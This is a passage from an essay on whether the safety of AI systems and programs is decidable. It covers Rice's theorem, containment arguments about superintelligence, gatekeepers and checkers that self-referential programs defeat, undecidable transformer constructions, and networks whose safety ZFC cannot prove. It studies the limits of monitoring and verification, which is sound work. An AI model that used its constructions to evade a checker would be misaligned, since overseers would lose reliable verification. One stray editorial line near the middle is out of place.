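Tarski's procedure does not cover the sigmoid, σ(x) = e^x/(e^x + 1), or the closely related tanh, because both involve the exponential function. It has been an open problem since the 1950s whether an algorithm can decide all statements about real numbers when the language also includes e^x, and Bollig's notes still list the answer as unknown. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in the 1990s that such an algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true.

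Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, prove that verifying networks with a certain set of activation functions is decidable if and only if Tarski's open problem has a positive answer. The set consists of ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, a less common function defined as ln(ReLU(x) + 1). One direction is straightforward, because y = σ(x) is the same as y(1 + e^x) = e^x. For the other, they recover the logarithm from the activation functions. For any r between 0 and 1,

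σ⁻¹(r) − 2 tanh⁻¹(r) + NLReLU(r) = ln r.

Logarithms let us express e^x and also multiplication, since multiplying positive numbers means adding their logarithms. This direction uses NLReLU, so it doesn't show that verifying networks with only sigmoids is as hard as Tarski's problem. *Verisig* (2018) proves that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, under mild assumptions.

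*Verisig* explains that the problem also becomes decidable for deeper sigmoid networks if one relaxes every constraint by a small amount δ. Isac and colleagues note that finding the range of a network's outputs up to a fixed error is NP-complete for both ReLU and sigmoid networks.

On an actual computer, a sigmoid that takes a 16-bit number is a table with 65,536 entries, so Tarski's problem does not affect whether the deployed system's safety is decidable. But because of rounding, a proof about real numbers may not apply to the deployed system. Ladner and colleagues describe how an input very close to the boundary can count as a counterexample in one program and not in another, depending on details such as the order of additions. The 2026 contest therefore ran every proposed counterexample on one fixed version of the software. If the output met the conditions for a counterexample only to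 within 0.0001, the organisers did not count it as evidence against another tool's proof of safety.

### True statements with no short proof

Better verifiers often find short proofs where checking every case would take impractically long. But some finite truths have no short proof in a given theory. The standard example is Con(n), the statement that no ZFC proof of n or fewer symbols derives a contradiction. Each Con(n) is a finite question because there are only finitely many strings up to that length to check. If ZFC is consistent, every Con(n) is true, and even Robinson arithmetic proves each one.

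Writing down Con(n) takes only about log n symbols, because the number n has about log n digits. Harvey Friedman showed that the shortest proof of Con(n) in ZFC has at least n^ε symbols for large n, where ε is a fixed positive number. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) points out that this lower bound is exponential in the length of the statement. For n = 10^100, the statement contains a number with 101 digits. If ε were 1/2, and n were large enough for the bound to apply, every proof would need at least 10^50 symbols. Pavel Pudlák proved an upper bound that is polynomial in n, and *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) notes that his bound holds for a large class of natural theories.

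The lower bound comes from a finite version of Gödel's argument, which uses the sentence "this sentence has no proof in ZFC with n symbols or fewer". If the sentence had such a proof, ZFC would also prove that the proof exists, and would therefore be inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, the sentence is true and its shortest proof has more than n symbols. Careful accounting of proof lengths gives a similar bound for Con(n).

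*Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) derives Gödel's second theorem from the result. If ZFC proved its own consistency, substituting the number n would give a proof of each Con(n) in only about log n symbols, which is below Friedman's lower bound.

The same substitution works if we add the axiom "ZFC is consistent", which gives a short proof of every Con(n). Whether a short proof exists therefore depends on the theory. But this proof will not persuade someone who doubts the new axiom. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) considers a sceptic who accepts only weaker principles and wants to know whether it is worth searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. If certain conjectures by Pudlák and others are right, any proof she would accept is much longer than the contradictions it rules out, so she could read all of it and still have reason to keep searching.

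A safety claim can have this form, since a program with a step limit could search for a contradiction in ZFC and issue a forbidden command if it finds one. Besides proof length, computational difficulty can also be an obstacle. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the weights of some networks determine properties that no efficient method can find, even with full access to those weights.

### Infeasible or independent

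A question is infeasible if answering it would take more time, memory or money than anyone has. Whether a question is infeasible depends on the methods available, so it can change. A better verifier might settle the question, or the developer might train a network that is easier to verify, or prove the property for a narrower set of inputs. If the question is instead independent of the axioms being used, faster computers and better search can't settle it, because no proof or refutation from those axioms exists.

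If a system has limits on its inputs, precision and running time, ZFC always proves the right answer about whether it is safe. The system's safety therefore can't be independent of ZFC, though it can be infeasible to establish. As with Con(n), a new axiom might make the proof much shorter.

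## Rice's theorem and why no checker works for every system

In principle, one algorithm can decide the safety of every system that has fixed limits. People who call the safety of AI systems undecidable are usually thinking of Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It covers all programs, including those with no limit on their memory or running time.

### The theorem and its proof

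We can number the programs in a general-purpose programming language and write φₓ for the function that program x computes. If program x runs forever on an input, φₓ has no value for that input.

A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on the function that a program computes. For example, halting on every input is a semantic property, but having at most 100 lines is not, because adding useless lines to a program doesn't change the function it computes. A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one does not.

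Rice's theorem states that for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm correctly decides for every program x whether x has the property.

The proof of Rice's theorem starts from the halting theorem, which can be proved by contradiction. Suppose a program D always stops and correctly determines whether any program e halts on any input w. We can then write a program G that takes a number n and runs D to check whether program n halts on input n. G loops forever if D outputs yes and stops if D outputs no. G itself has a number, g. When G runs on input g, it loops if D outputs that it halts, and halts if D outputs that it loops. D is wrong in both cases, so no such program exists.

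Rice's theorem follows in four steps:

1. Consider a program that runs forever on every input, and suppose that it lacks the property. (If it has the property, use the opposite property instead, since an algorithm that decides one also decides the other.)
2. Because the property is non-trivial, some program q has it.
3. Given any program e and input w, write a new program that first runs e on w and ignores the result. If that run ends, the new program runs q on its own input and returns q's output. Anyone can write this program without knowing whether e halts on w.
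4. If e halts on w, the new program computes the same function as q and so has the property. If e runs forever, the new program never outputs anything and so lacks it. An algorithm that decides the property would therefore solve the halting problem.

The file assistant issues commands while it runs and may never stop, so its behaviour includes those commands as well as any final output. The same proof works for the property "sometimes issues a forbidden delete command". A program that runs forever without issuing any commands lacks this property, and q can be any program that has it.

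### From halting to harm

The best-known safety version comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They assume that a program Harm(R, D) can tell whether running program R on input D will harm humans, and that the programming language has an operation, HarmHumans(), that harms them. Their program HaltHarm takes a Turing machine T and an input I, runs T on I in isolation, and then calls HarmHumans(). HaltHarm harms humans exactly when T halts on I, so Harm would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

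HaltHarm is a fixed program, and no algorithm can determine for every input whether it will do harm. But a developer can easily tell that it is unsafe to release, because it does harm whenever someone gives it a machine that halts.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this theorem to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent program must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, and that its input includes everything such a machine could run. They conclude that containment, meaning allowing a run if and only if it will do no harm, is incomputable. But the assumption describes what the system can do, which doesn't determine what it will do. For example, an interpreter with no connection to a disk can simulate every Turing machine, but it will never delete a file.

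The theorem also concerns prediction. A monitor could let HaltHarm run and block any call to HarmHumans() without solving the halting problem. Real harm is harder to block because nobody can list all the operations that cause it, but the theorem leaves out that difficulty because it defines harm as a single named operation. *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement from IMDEA Networks, the institute of one of the paper's authors, goes further than the theorem by presenting the work as showing that nobody could control such an AI.

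Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can decide whether a machine is intelligent. They state the theorem for any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, leaving out the word "semantic". In that form it is false, since the number of states is a non-trivial property that anyone can check by counting. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that the omission matters. If ChatGPT took a year to answer each question, people would probably think it less intelligent, even if the answers were the same. A property that depends on speed isn't semantic, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it.

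A property that Rice's theorem doesn't cover can still be undecidable. One example is whether an assistant always answers within a time limit that depends on the message's length. For any program e and input w, we can build an assistant that responds to a message of n characters by simulating e on w for n steps. If e halts within those steps, the assistant loops forever. Otherwise it answers "OK". As long as the limit leaves enough time for the simulation, this assistant always meets it if and only if e never halts on w. Deciding whether an assistant always meets its limit would therefore solve the halting problem, which is undecidable.

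### Networks that read inputs of any length

Rice's theorem applies only to languages that can express every program. A class of neural networks may not be that expressive, so undecidability for networks needs its own proof. Sälzer and colleagues give one for transformer encoders. Each encoder in their proof has fixed weights and runs only once on its input, but the input can have any length.

The proof starts from a tiling problem. We are given a finite set of tile types and lists of which types may be next to each other in a row and which may be above each other. We must fill a triangle that has one tile in the first row, two in the second, three in the third and so on, for any number of rows, beginning with a given start tile and ending with a given final tile.

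This is the halting problem in another form. Each row records the tape of a Turing machine at one moment. A triangle has enough room because a machine that starts at the left end of its tape can change at most i cells in i steps. The rules for neighbouring tiles ensure that each row follows from the previous one by a legal step, and the final tile means the machine has halted. A correct tiling therefore exists if and only if the machine halts.

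The encoder reads the tiles as one long word, row after row, and accepts the word if it describes a correct tiling. It has four layers:

- The first two layers work out each tile's row and column. Position p belongs to the row whose number is the count of triangular numbers 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on up to p − 1, if we number the rows from zero.
- The third layer compares neighbours. It has one attention head for the previous tile, one for the next tile, and one for the tile in the same column of the following row. For a tile in row i, that last tile is i + 1 positions further on.
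- The fourth layer collects the results and accepts only if every check succeeded.

If accepting a word counts as forbidden behaviour, this encoder is safe exactly when the Turing machine never halts. So no algorithm can decide, for every such encoder, whether it is safe.

The proof uses hardmax attention, which lets a head pick out exactly the right tile, and a positional encoding that includes the running sum 1 + 2 + … + p. The first version of the theorem uses exact arithmetic, while the second limits numbers to about log n bits for an input of length n. That precision is enough because the numbers in the calculation grow only polynomially with n.

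Even the second version needs more precision as inputs get longer. At position one million, the running sum is about 500 billion and takes 39 bits to write exactly. With a fixed number of bits the question becomes decidable, as the previous section explained, and the softmax case is still open. Families of networks can also be proved undecidable in other ways, including through Hilbert's tenth problem, which concerns whole-number solutions of polynomial equations.

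### What evidence can confirm

A checker may be useful even if it doesn't always give an answer. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) examines what such a checker can still achieve. He or she imagines an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper, but the theorems are about program verification and hold no matter who wrote the programs. They would apply to scripts the file assistant writes, but not directly to its weights.

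The gatekeeper may approve or reject a program only with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a computer can check. For example, the certificate for a program that does something forbidden could be the number of steps it takes to do so. Pérez-Acle calls a category of programs confirmable if some procedure eventually finds a certificate for every program in the category and for no others. The procedure may search forever when a program is outside the category.

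| Requirement | Are the violations confirmable? | Is compliance confirmable? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: never performs the forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality: publishes the same sequence whichever of two secrets it receives | No | No |
| Response: eventually answers every input | No | No |
| Any of these, judged only on the first T steps | Yes | Yes |

The safety row repeats the difference between Σ1 and Π1 statements. For confidentiality, Pérez-Acle uses two programs. One simulates e on w and publishes the secret only if the simulation halts, so it complies exactly when e runs forever. The other publishes a 0 immediately if the secret is 0, but only after the simulation halts if the secret is 1, so it leaks exactly when e runs forever. A procedure that could confirm every case of compliance, or every case of a leak, could also confirm every case of a program running forever,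 which no procedure can do.

Confidentiality was a Π1 requirement in the payroll example, where two different replies proved a leak. It is Π2 here because a program can also leak by staying silent. If one run has published something and the other has not, an observer can't tell whether the second run is slow or will never publish.

For the response property, the assistant that simulates the program e for n steps shows that no checker can confirm every case of compliance. A program that answers only once e halts shows that no checker can confirm every violation.

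A "no" in the table means that no procedure can check every program in the category, but many individual programs are still easy to check. For example, we can tell that a script deletes nothing if it contains no delete command.

Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook cannot certify, provided the rulebook never certifies an unsafe program. The program, q, searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A certificate for q would make q unsafe, but the rulebook never certifies unsafe programs, so no certificate exists. The program therefore searches forever and is safe. Its code is only a fixed amount longer than the rulebook's checking program. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple rulebooks, and the extra code was between 938 and 949 characters.

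### A time limit helps, but not with speed

If the gatekeeper only has to determine whether a program will misbehave in its first T steps, it can run the program for T steps in a sandbox. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster in the worst case.

The proof uses a program that runs the checker on the program's own code. If the checker approves the program, the program performs the forbidden operation, and if the checker rejects it, the program does nothing. Any verdict that comes early enough for the program to act on it is therefore wrong. A checker that is always right must take about T steps on this program, up to a constant factor, as long as programs can simulate one another efficiently. The program is short because its length grows only with the number of digits in T.

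In a small experiment, Pérez-Acle wrote such a program against each of eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the whole run was always right. The other seven were always wrong, including one that simulated half the run and one that searched the code for the forbidden operation.

By the same argument, a checker that must be right about every machine with m bits of memory needs at least about 2^m steps. A faster checker has to make mistakes or sometimes decline to answer.

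### Random programs rarely cause trouble

These constructions are designed to be hard to judge. To see how often programs are hard to judge by accident, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple three-register machine, with 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. A bounded test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and approved it if nothing forbidden had happened. The reference answers came from programs whose behaviour could be proved, for example because they halted or repeated an earlier state.

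About 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. Their median first violation came between steps 2 and 6, depending on program length. Among unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test 2.9% and a 32-step test 0.2%. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

The results for confidentiality were different. The bounded test rejected a program if its two runs had published different sequences when time ran out. However long the test ran, it wrongly rejected some compliant programs, up to 0.37% of them. At 4,096 steps it wrongly rejected 5,434 programs, each of which published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds. Comparing only as many items as both runs have published would avoid this error, but the test would then approve a program that leaks the secret by going silent in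 one of its runs.

Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction arises in adversarial programs, not typical ones. The experiment supports this for random programs, but it excluded those whose behaviour none of the methods could settle, which are the ones most likely to be hard. We can also infer little from the results about trained networks or the code they write, since neither is a random sequence of instructions.

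Another experiment used a program that searches the even numbers greater than 2 and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. It ran for a million steps without performing the operation, but only a proof of the conjecture would show that it is safe.

### A broader claim of unverifiability

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can certify a truly general AI as safe and guarantee that it stays safe as it modifies itself. The argument combines Rice's theorem with results by Gödel and Boris Trakhtenbrot. Its central claim about fixed systems is that no procedure certifies all of them infallibly, completely and efficiently. This follows from Rice's theorem if "all" includes systems with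 unlimited memory, but several of the further steps do not hold.

Gumbau Mezquita infers from Rice's theorem that evaluating the alignment of a Turing-complete AGI is undecidable. But Rice's theorem is about the set of all programs, and a single AGI is only one of them. The argument from Gödel's theorem has a similar gap, because the theorem guarantees that some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, but not that a statement about a particular AGI's safety is one of them.

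Gumbau Mezquita uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem to answer the objection that real hardware is finite. The theorem is that no algorithm can list all the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. The proof represents a machine's run as a finite structure of times and tape cells, and constructs a sentence that is true in some such structure exactly when the machine halts. The theorem does imply that no general method can settle every claim about finite hardware of every size, but a particular claim may still have a simple proof. The invariant for the delete filter, for instance, holds for disks of every size. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that an exhaustive search can decide safety for any one finite configuration.

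For that search, the paper claims that no sub-exponential method works in the worst case if P ≠ PSPACE. That assumption means that some problems solvable with polynomial memory have no polynomial-time algorithm, so it rules out only polynomial-time methods. It doesn't rule out a method that takes n^(log n) steps, which is slower than any polynomial but still sub-exponential.

The theorem about self-modification is sound. Let Φ be a computable rule that turns each program into its next version, and suppose the function the new version computes depends only on the function the old version computes. Suppose also that Φ makes some safe program unsafe, and that a program that never produces an output counts as unsafe and stays unsafe after Φ is applied. Then "Φ leaves the program's safety status unchanged" is a non-trivial semantic property, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm decides it for every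 program.

In Gumbau Mezquita's example, an algorithm can tell whether the next version of a program known to be safe will also be safe, contrary to the paper's conclusion that no algorithm can. A program in the example is safe if it answers every input, and Φ produces a next version that answers no input except possibly 0. The next version of a safe program is therefore always unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is correct for every program known to be safe. The undecidable cases are programs whose current safety is unknown.

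The paper also argues that a second AI can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because a verifier that must finish in finite time can observe only finitely many of the system's responses, and the system could misbehave on all the others. This is a valid objection to testing, but a verifier that reads the code can prove something about infinitely many inputs at once, as the delete filter shows.

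### All programs or one

The main dispute is whether any of this matters to a developer checking one system. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, argues that it mostly does not, because Alfonseca and colleagues' proof concerns arbitrary programs, while developers study particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER adds that engineers could design an AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is pessimistic about containing AI, also notes that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs".

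The critics are right about the logic. Under the theorem, every checker fails on some program, but no single program makes every checker fail, as the argument about printing YES or NO showed. The same applies to proofs. Anyone who knows that a rulebook is sound can see that the program q it misses is safe and can add that fact to the rulebook, although the larger rulebook will miss a different program.

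Suppose a program searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and deletes a file if it finds one. For more than three centuries, nobody could have proved this program safe. Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem in the 1990s showed that it is safe, even though no general checker exists for the family of programs it belongs to.

This doesn't show that a proof of safety exists for any given network, or that anyone could find one. CSER accepts that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and calls this a great potential source of risk.

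By contrast, Alfonseca and colleagues argue that restricting attention to simple classes of programs doesn't help with superintelligence, because such a system would use a Turing-complete language and take the state of the world as its input. They add that machine learning makes its eventual behaviour even harder to foresee. Their point about machine learning suggests a stronger reply to CSER. Developers get a network by training it instead of writing it themselves, so they must judge whatever training produces and need a method that works for many possible networks.

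I think is the wrong register here, so the reply needs testing on its merits.

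## A network whose safety ZFC cannot prove

Rice's theorem doesn't identify a particular system whose safety can't be proved, but we can construct one. It is a small transformer that is safe if ZFC is consistent, although ZFC cannot prove that it is safe.

### From a family to a single system

In some classes of systems, such as the encoders built from tiling problems, a computer can recognise a forbidden run, but no algorithm can sort the safe systems from the unsafe ones. By Poonen's argument, ZFC cannot settle every question about such a class. Moreover, some of the systems that ZFC fails to prove safe must be safe.

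Suppose ZFC is consistent and can prove the safety of every safe system in the class. For any given system, we could then search for a forbidden run and a ZFC proof of safety at the same time, and one search would always end. Its answer would be right, because ZFC can refute the safety of an unsafe system by checking its forbidden run, and so can't also prove it safe. But no algorithm can decide safety for this class, so if ZFC is consistent, at least one system in the class is safe and has no safety proof in ZFC. The same holds for any stronger consistent theory whose axioms a computer can list.

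### Hilbert's tenth problem

An example can start from Hilbert's tenth problem, posed in 1900. It asks for a method to decide whether any given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in integers. The version used here asks for solutions in the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, which is equally hard.

No such method exists. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. They showed how to compute, for every program, a polynomial p such that p = 0 has a solution exactly when the program halts. A method for solving Hilbert's problem would therefore solve the halting problem.

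Roughly, a solution is a record of the halting run. Some of the unknowns encode the program's memory at every step as one very long number, and the equation holds only if each step follows from the one before. Packing a long record into one number requires exponentially large numbers, and the hard part was describing exponential growth using only polynomials. The equation x² − 2y² = 1 illustrates how this can work. Its solutions begin with x = 1, 3, 17, 99, 577, and from 17 onwards each value of x is nearly six times the one before.

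### From an equation to a transformer

*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) shows how to turn any polynomial equation into a transformer that accepts exactly the inputs that encode a solution. Each unknown gets its own letter, and its value is the number of times that letter occurs. If a stands for x and b for y, the word aaabb encodes x = 3 and y = 2. The transformer has no positional encoding, so ababa encodes the same values.

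Every position gets the same attention score. Softmax then gives every position the same weight, so an attention layer simply computes an average. For x² − 2y² = 1, and a word of length L including an end marker, the calculation goes like this:

1. The first attention layer computes the share of each letter. These are x/L for a, y/L for b and 1/L for the end marker.
2. A ReLU layer copies x/L to the positions that hold an a and puts 0 everywhere else. It can do this because ReLU(u − (1 − v)) equals u when v is 1 and 0 when v is 0, for any u between 0 and 1.
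3. The second attention layer averages again. Since x of the L positions hold the value x/L, the average is x²/L². The same steps give y²/L² and, from the end marker, 1/L².
4. A final ReLU layer computes (1 − |p|)/L², where p = x² − 2y² − 1. The network accepts if this output is positive.

Because p is an integer, 1 − |p| is positive only when p is 0, so the network accepts exactly the solutions. (Sälzer and colleagues test 1 − p² in their general construction. The absolute value, which is ReLU(p) + ReLU(−p), keeps this example to two attention layers.)

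The network for x² − 2y² = 0 is the same except that p = x² − 2y². The table shows both networks on a few inputs.

| Equation | x | y | L | p | Output | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² − 2y² = 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 1/36 | Yes |
| x² − 2y² = 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 6 | −1/5 | No |
| x² − 2y² = 1 | 17 | 12 | 30 | 0 | 1/900 | Yes |
| x² − 2y² = 0 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 8 | −1/7 | No |
| x² − 2y² = 0 | 7 | 5 | 13 | −1 | 0 | No |

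If accepting means doing something forbidden, the first network is unsafe because it accepts aaabb. The second network is safe on all of its infinitely many inputs, by the usual proof that √2 is irrational. If it accepted a word, the counts would satisfy x² = 2y², and both would be positive because inputs can't be empty. Then x would be even, and writing x = 2z gives y² = 2z², so y and z would solve the same equation with smaller positive numbers. Repeating this step would produce smaller and smaller positive whole numbers forever, which is impossible.

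The last row of the table shows why exact arithmetic matters. The second network's output is exactly 0 whenever x² and 2y² differ by 1, which happens for infinitely many inputs. If a rounding error turned one of those zeros into a tiny positive number, the network would accept. Sälzer and colleagues note that their main results still hold if the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input's length, but a fixed number of bits is not enough.

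Two attention layers are enough for every equation. A cubic such as x³ + y = 5 can be rewritten as two quadratic equations, z = x² and xz + y = 5, with an extra letter for z. To check that both equations hold, the network takes the smaller of the two test results, which ReLUs can compute because min(u, v) = u − ReLU(u − v).

So no algorithm can decide, for every two-layer softmax transformer of this kind, whether it accepts at least one input. The tiling proof needed hardmax attention and an elaborate positional encoding, and left the softmax case open. This construction settles that case for transformers whose precision has no fixed limit. Sälzer and colleagues show that the result does not hold for one-layer transformers.

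### Tying the network to the consistency of ZFC

A program can go through all ZFC proofs in order and halt if it finds one that ends in 0 = 1. By Matiyasevich's theorem, some polynomial equation has a solution exactly when this program halts, that is, when ZFC is inconsistent. Merlin Carl and Boris Moroz constructed such an equation in 2012, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*. Theirs is for NBG, a theory that proves the same statements about sets as ZFC and so is inconsistent only if ZFC is.

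The consistency network is a two-layer transformer built from the equation, with its output connected to a forbidden delete command. It is safe exactly when ZFC is consistent, and ZFC can prove this equivalence because the construction uses only ordinary mathematics. If ZFC also proved that the network is safe, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if ZFC is consistent.

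If ZFC is consistent, the network is safe, but consistency alone doesn't rule out that ZFC proves the false statement that the network is unsafe. If ZFC is consistent, then so is ZFC with the added axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", yet this extended theory proves that the consistency network accepts some input, although the network accepts none. To rule this out for ZFC itself, we need to assume that whenever ZFC proves that some finite, checkable example exists, one does. Few mathematicians doubt this, but it is a stronger assumption than consistency.

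In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser showed how to avoid the extra assumption. His idea is easiest to see as a program, R, that can refer to its own code. R goes through the ZFC proofs in order. If it first finds a proof that R is safe, it issues a forbidden command. If it first finds a proof that R is unsafe, it stops and does nothing. Rosser's sentence is the statement that R is safe, which means that every ZFC proof of that same sentence comes after a ZFC proof of its negation.

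Assume only that ZFC is consistent, so that it doesn't prove both claims about R.

- Suppose ZFC proves that R is safe. Then R finds that proof and issues the forbidden command. ZFC can check this finite run, so it also proves that R is unsafe, which is a contradiction.
- Suppose ZFC proves that R is unsafe. Then R finds that proof and stops harmlessly. ZFC can check this run too, so it also proves that R is safe, which is again a contradiction.

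So ZFC neither proves nor refutes R's safety, which means R searches forever and is safe. Pérez-Acle's program q, with ZFC as its rulebook, does only the first half of what R does, so showing that ZFC can't refute q's safety requires the stronger assumption.

As before, there is an equation that has a solution exactly when R issues the forbidden command, and a two-layer softmax transformer that accepts exactly the solutions of that equation. If ZFC is consistent, it can neither prove nor refute that this transformer is safe.

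The safety claim is independent of ZFC, but not of every theory. If we add the axiom "ZFC is consistent", the enlarged theory proves that both networks are safe, because the reasoning above needs no other assumption beyond ZFC. But the enlarged theory has its own Rosser program.

### How small the examples can be

The equation behind the consistency network may be enormous. Turing machines give a better idea of how simple a system can be and still have behavior that ZFC cannot settle, because people have competed to find the smallest such machines. The usual measure of size is the number of states in a machine with two symbols and one tape, which starts blank.

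The first explicit machine appeared in Adam Yedidia's thesis, *A relatively small turing machine whose behavior is independent of set theory* (2015), and had 340,943 states. By May 2016, Yedidia and Scott Aaronson had a version with 7,910 states. It halts if and only if a statement by Harvey Friedman about graphs is false. Proving that it runs forever requires assuming a large cardinal axiom. According to BusyBeaverWiki, the machine also relies on a result by Friedman that has no published proof.

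Stefan O'Rear avoided both problems with a program that searches directly for a contradiction in a system equivalent to ZFC, as Aaronson reported in *Three announcements*. O'Rear had reduced it to 748 states before the end of that month. The record then fell slowly, reaching 432 states in August 2025. In October 2026, four people brought it down to 215 in under two weeks, three of them with help from ChatGPT or Claude. Vladimir Reshetnikov's machine of 21 October 2026 holds the current record and comes with a computer-checked proof.

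A machine with 215 states and two symbols has at most 430 rules, which fit in roughly half a kilobyte. ZFC can determine whether any machine with five or fewer states halts. So the smallest machine whose halting is independent of ZFC has between 6 and 215 states, and Aaronson has conjectured that 20 states are enough.

A machine with only 493 states, from February 2026, does the same for a stronger theory. Whether it halts is independent of ZFC plus an axiom that says arbitrarily large "subtle" cardinals exist. That theory can prove that the 215-state machine never halts.

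These machines also give a second kind of network. The two-token network in the loop with unlimited memory outputs B exactly when its Turing machine halts. If that network serves as the rule table of the 215-state machine, ZFC can't prove that the loop never outputs B, even though the loop has only one starting point, a blank memory. The consistency network makes a single pass, and its input is unlimited rather than its memory.

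### Programs that depend on a famous conjecture

A program's safety can be hard to prove even when it doesn't depend on ZFC's consistency. Pérez-Acle's program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. Yedidia built a 7,902-state Turing machine for the same search, and Aaronson announced a 4,888-state one in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*. In November 2024, Yijun Leng reported in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive that 25 states are enough. A 25-state machine has at most 50 rules, which anyone can read in a minute or two and still not know whether it halts.

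Goldbach's conjecture was still open in early December 2026. *6 powers of 2 in the Linnik–Goldbach problem* (Li and Liu, 2026) made partial progress by proving that every sufficiently large even number is the sum of two primes and at most six powers of 2. This doesn't show that the program is safe, because the result allows the extra powers of 2 and leaves out some smaller numbers. Nobody has shown that the conjecture is independent of ZFC either, so for now the program's safety is only an open question.

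Until November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis was in the same position. It concerns where a certain function of complex numbers equals zero, which doesn't sound like something a simple search could refute. But Jeffrey Lagarias showed that it is equivalent to an inequality about whole numbers. Let σ(n) be the sum of the divisors of n, and let H be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The hypothesis is true exactly when

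σ(n) ≤ H + e^H ln H

for every n ≥ 1. For n = 12, the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28 and the right side is about 28.3. A program can check one n after another and delete a file if the inequality ever fails. That program is safe exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. Yedidia and Aaronson also built a Turing machine for the hypothesis, with 5,372 states.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with the AI model Claude and written as 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof are correct. Several independent checkers had accepted the proof, including two that come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for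 the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

So the file-deleting program is safe, and it was already safe the week before, when nobody could prove it. The hypothesis had been open since 1859 and was still provable, so a long failure to prove a statement is weak evidence that it is independent of ZFC or any other axioms.

Lean's type theory is strong enough to prove that ZF is consistent, so a Lean proof doesn't automatically become a ZFC proof. BusyBeaverWiki raises the same issue about the proof that settled the five-state Turing machines, which is written in Rocq, another strong system. That proof uses no technique that ZF lacks. Someone would have to check whether the same is true of Alpöge's proof, but anyone who trusts Lean already knows that the program is safe.

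Some mathematicians are unhappy with the proof for a different reason. Maksym Radziwill of New York University told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that mathematics is about asking why something is true, and that this proof doesn't show why. That is a fair complaint about mathematics, but a correct proof that nobody understands is enough for someone who only needs to know whether a program will delete a file.

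### What these examples need

The consistency network must accept inputs of any length, and its precision must grow with the input. If either had a fixed limit, a finite search would settle whether the network is safe, and ZFC would prove the answer.

If ZFC were inconsistent, the network would be mathematically unsafe, but it would still never delete a file on a real computer because the input required would be too long. The letter counts in that input would have to encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Under the usual ways of coding proofs, a proof with 1,000 symbols becomes a number with hundreds of digits, and the input would need at least as many letters as that number. The number of atoms in the observable universe has only about 80 digits.

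People also chose the weights of these networks by hand so that the equivalence with ZFC's consistency would hold. Nobody appears to have shown that a safety property of a trained network is independent of ZFC. Doing so with the same method would require proving that the trained network carries out, without error, something like a search through proofs.

Sälzer and colleagues trained small softmax transformers on a related task. For each k from 1 to 5, a network had to recognise words in which the number of b's is at most the k-th power of the number of a's. The best networks were right on about 99% of test words with up to 500 letters, and on at least 94% of words with 501 to 1,000 letters. So training can find good approximations to polynomial tests, but an approximation isn't enough here. A network that is wrong about one word in twenty will probably accept some word that it should reject,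 and that word would prove it unsafe.

The question could arise more realistically from a request. Suppose an employee asks the file assistant to run the 215-state machine and, if the machine ever halts, to delete the payroll file, which is outside the assistant's folder. If the assistant has unlimited memory and follows instructions perfectly, ZFC can't prove that this request never leads to a forbidden deletion. But such an assistant would also delete the payroll file if the employee simply asked, so one short run is enough to prove it unsafe. If every command has to pass through the filter that discards deletions outside the folder, ZFC can prove that no forbidden command gets through, whether or not the machine halts.

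## What the continuum hypothesis can and cannot affect in machine learning

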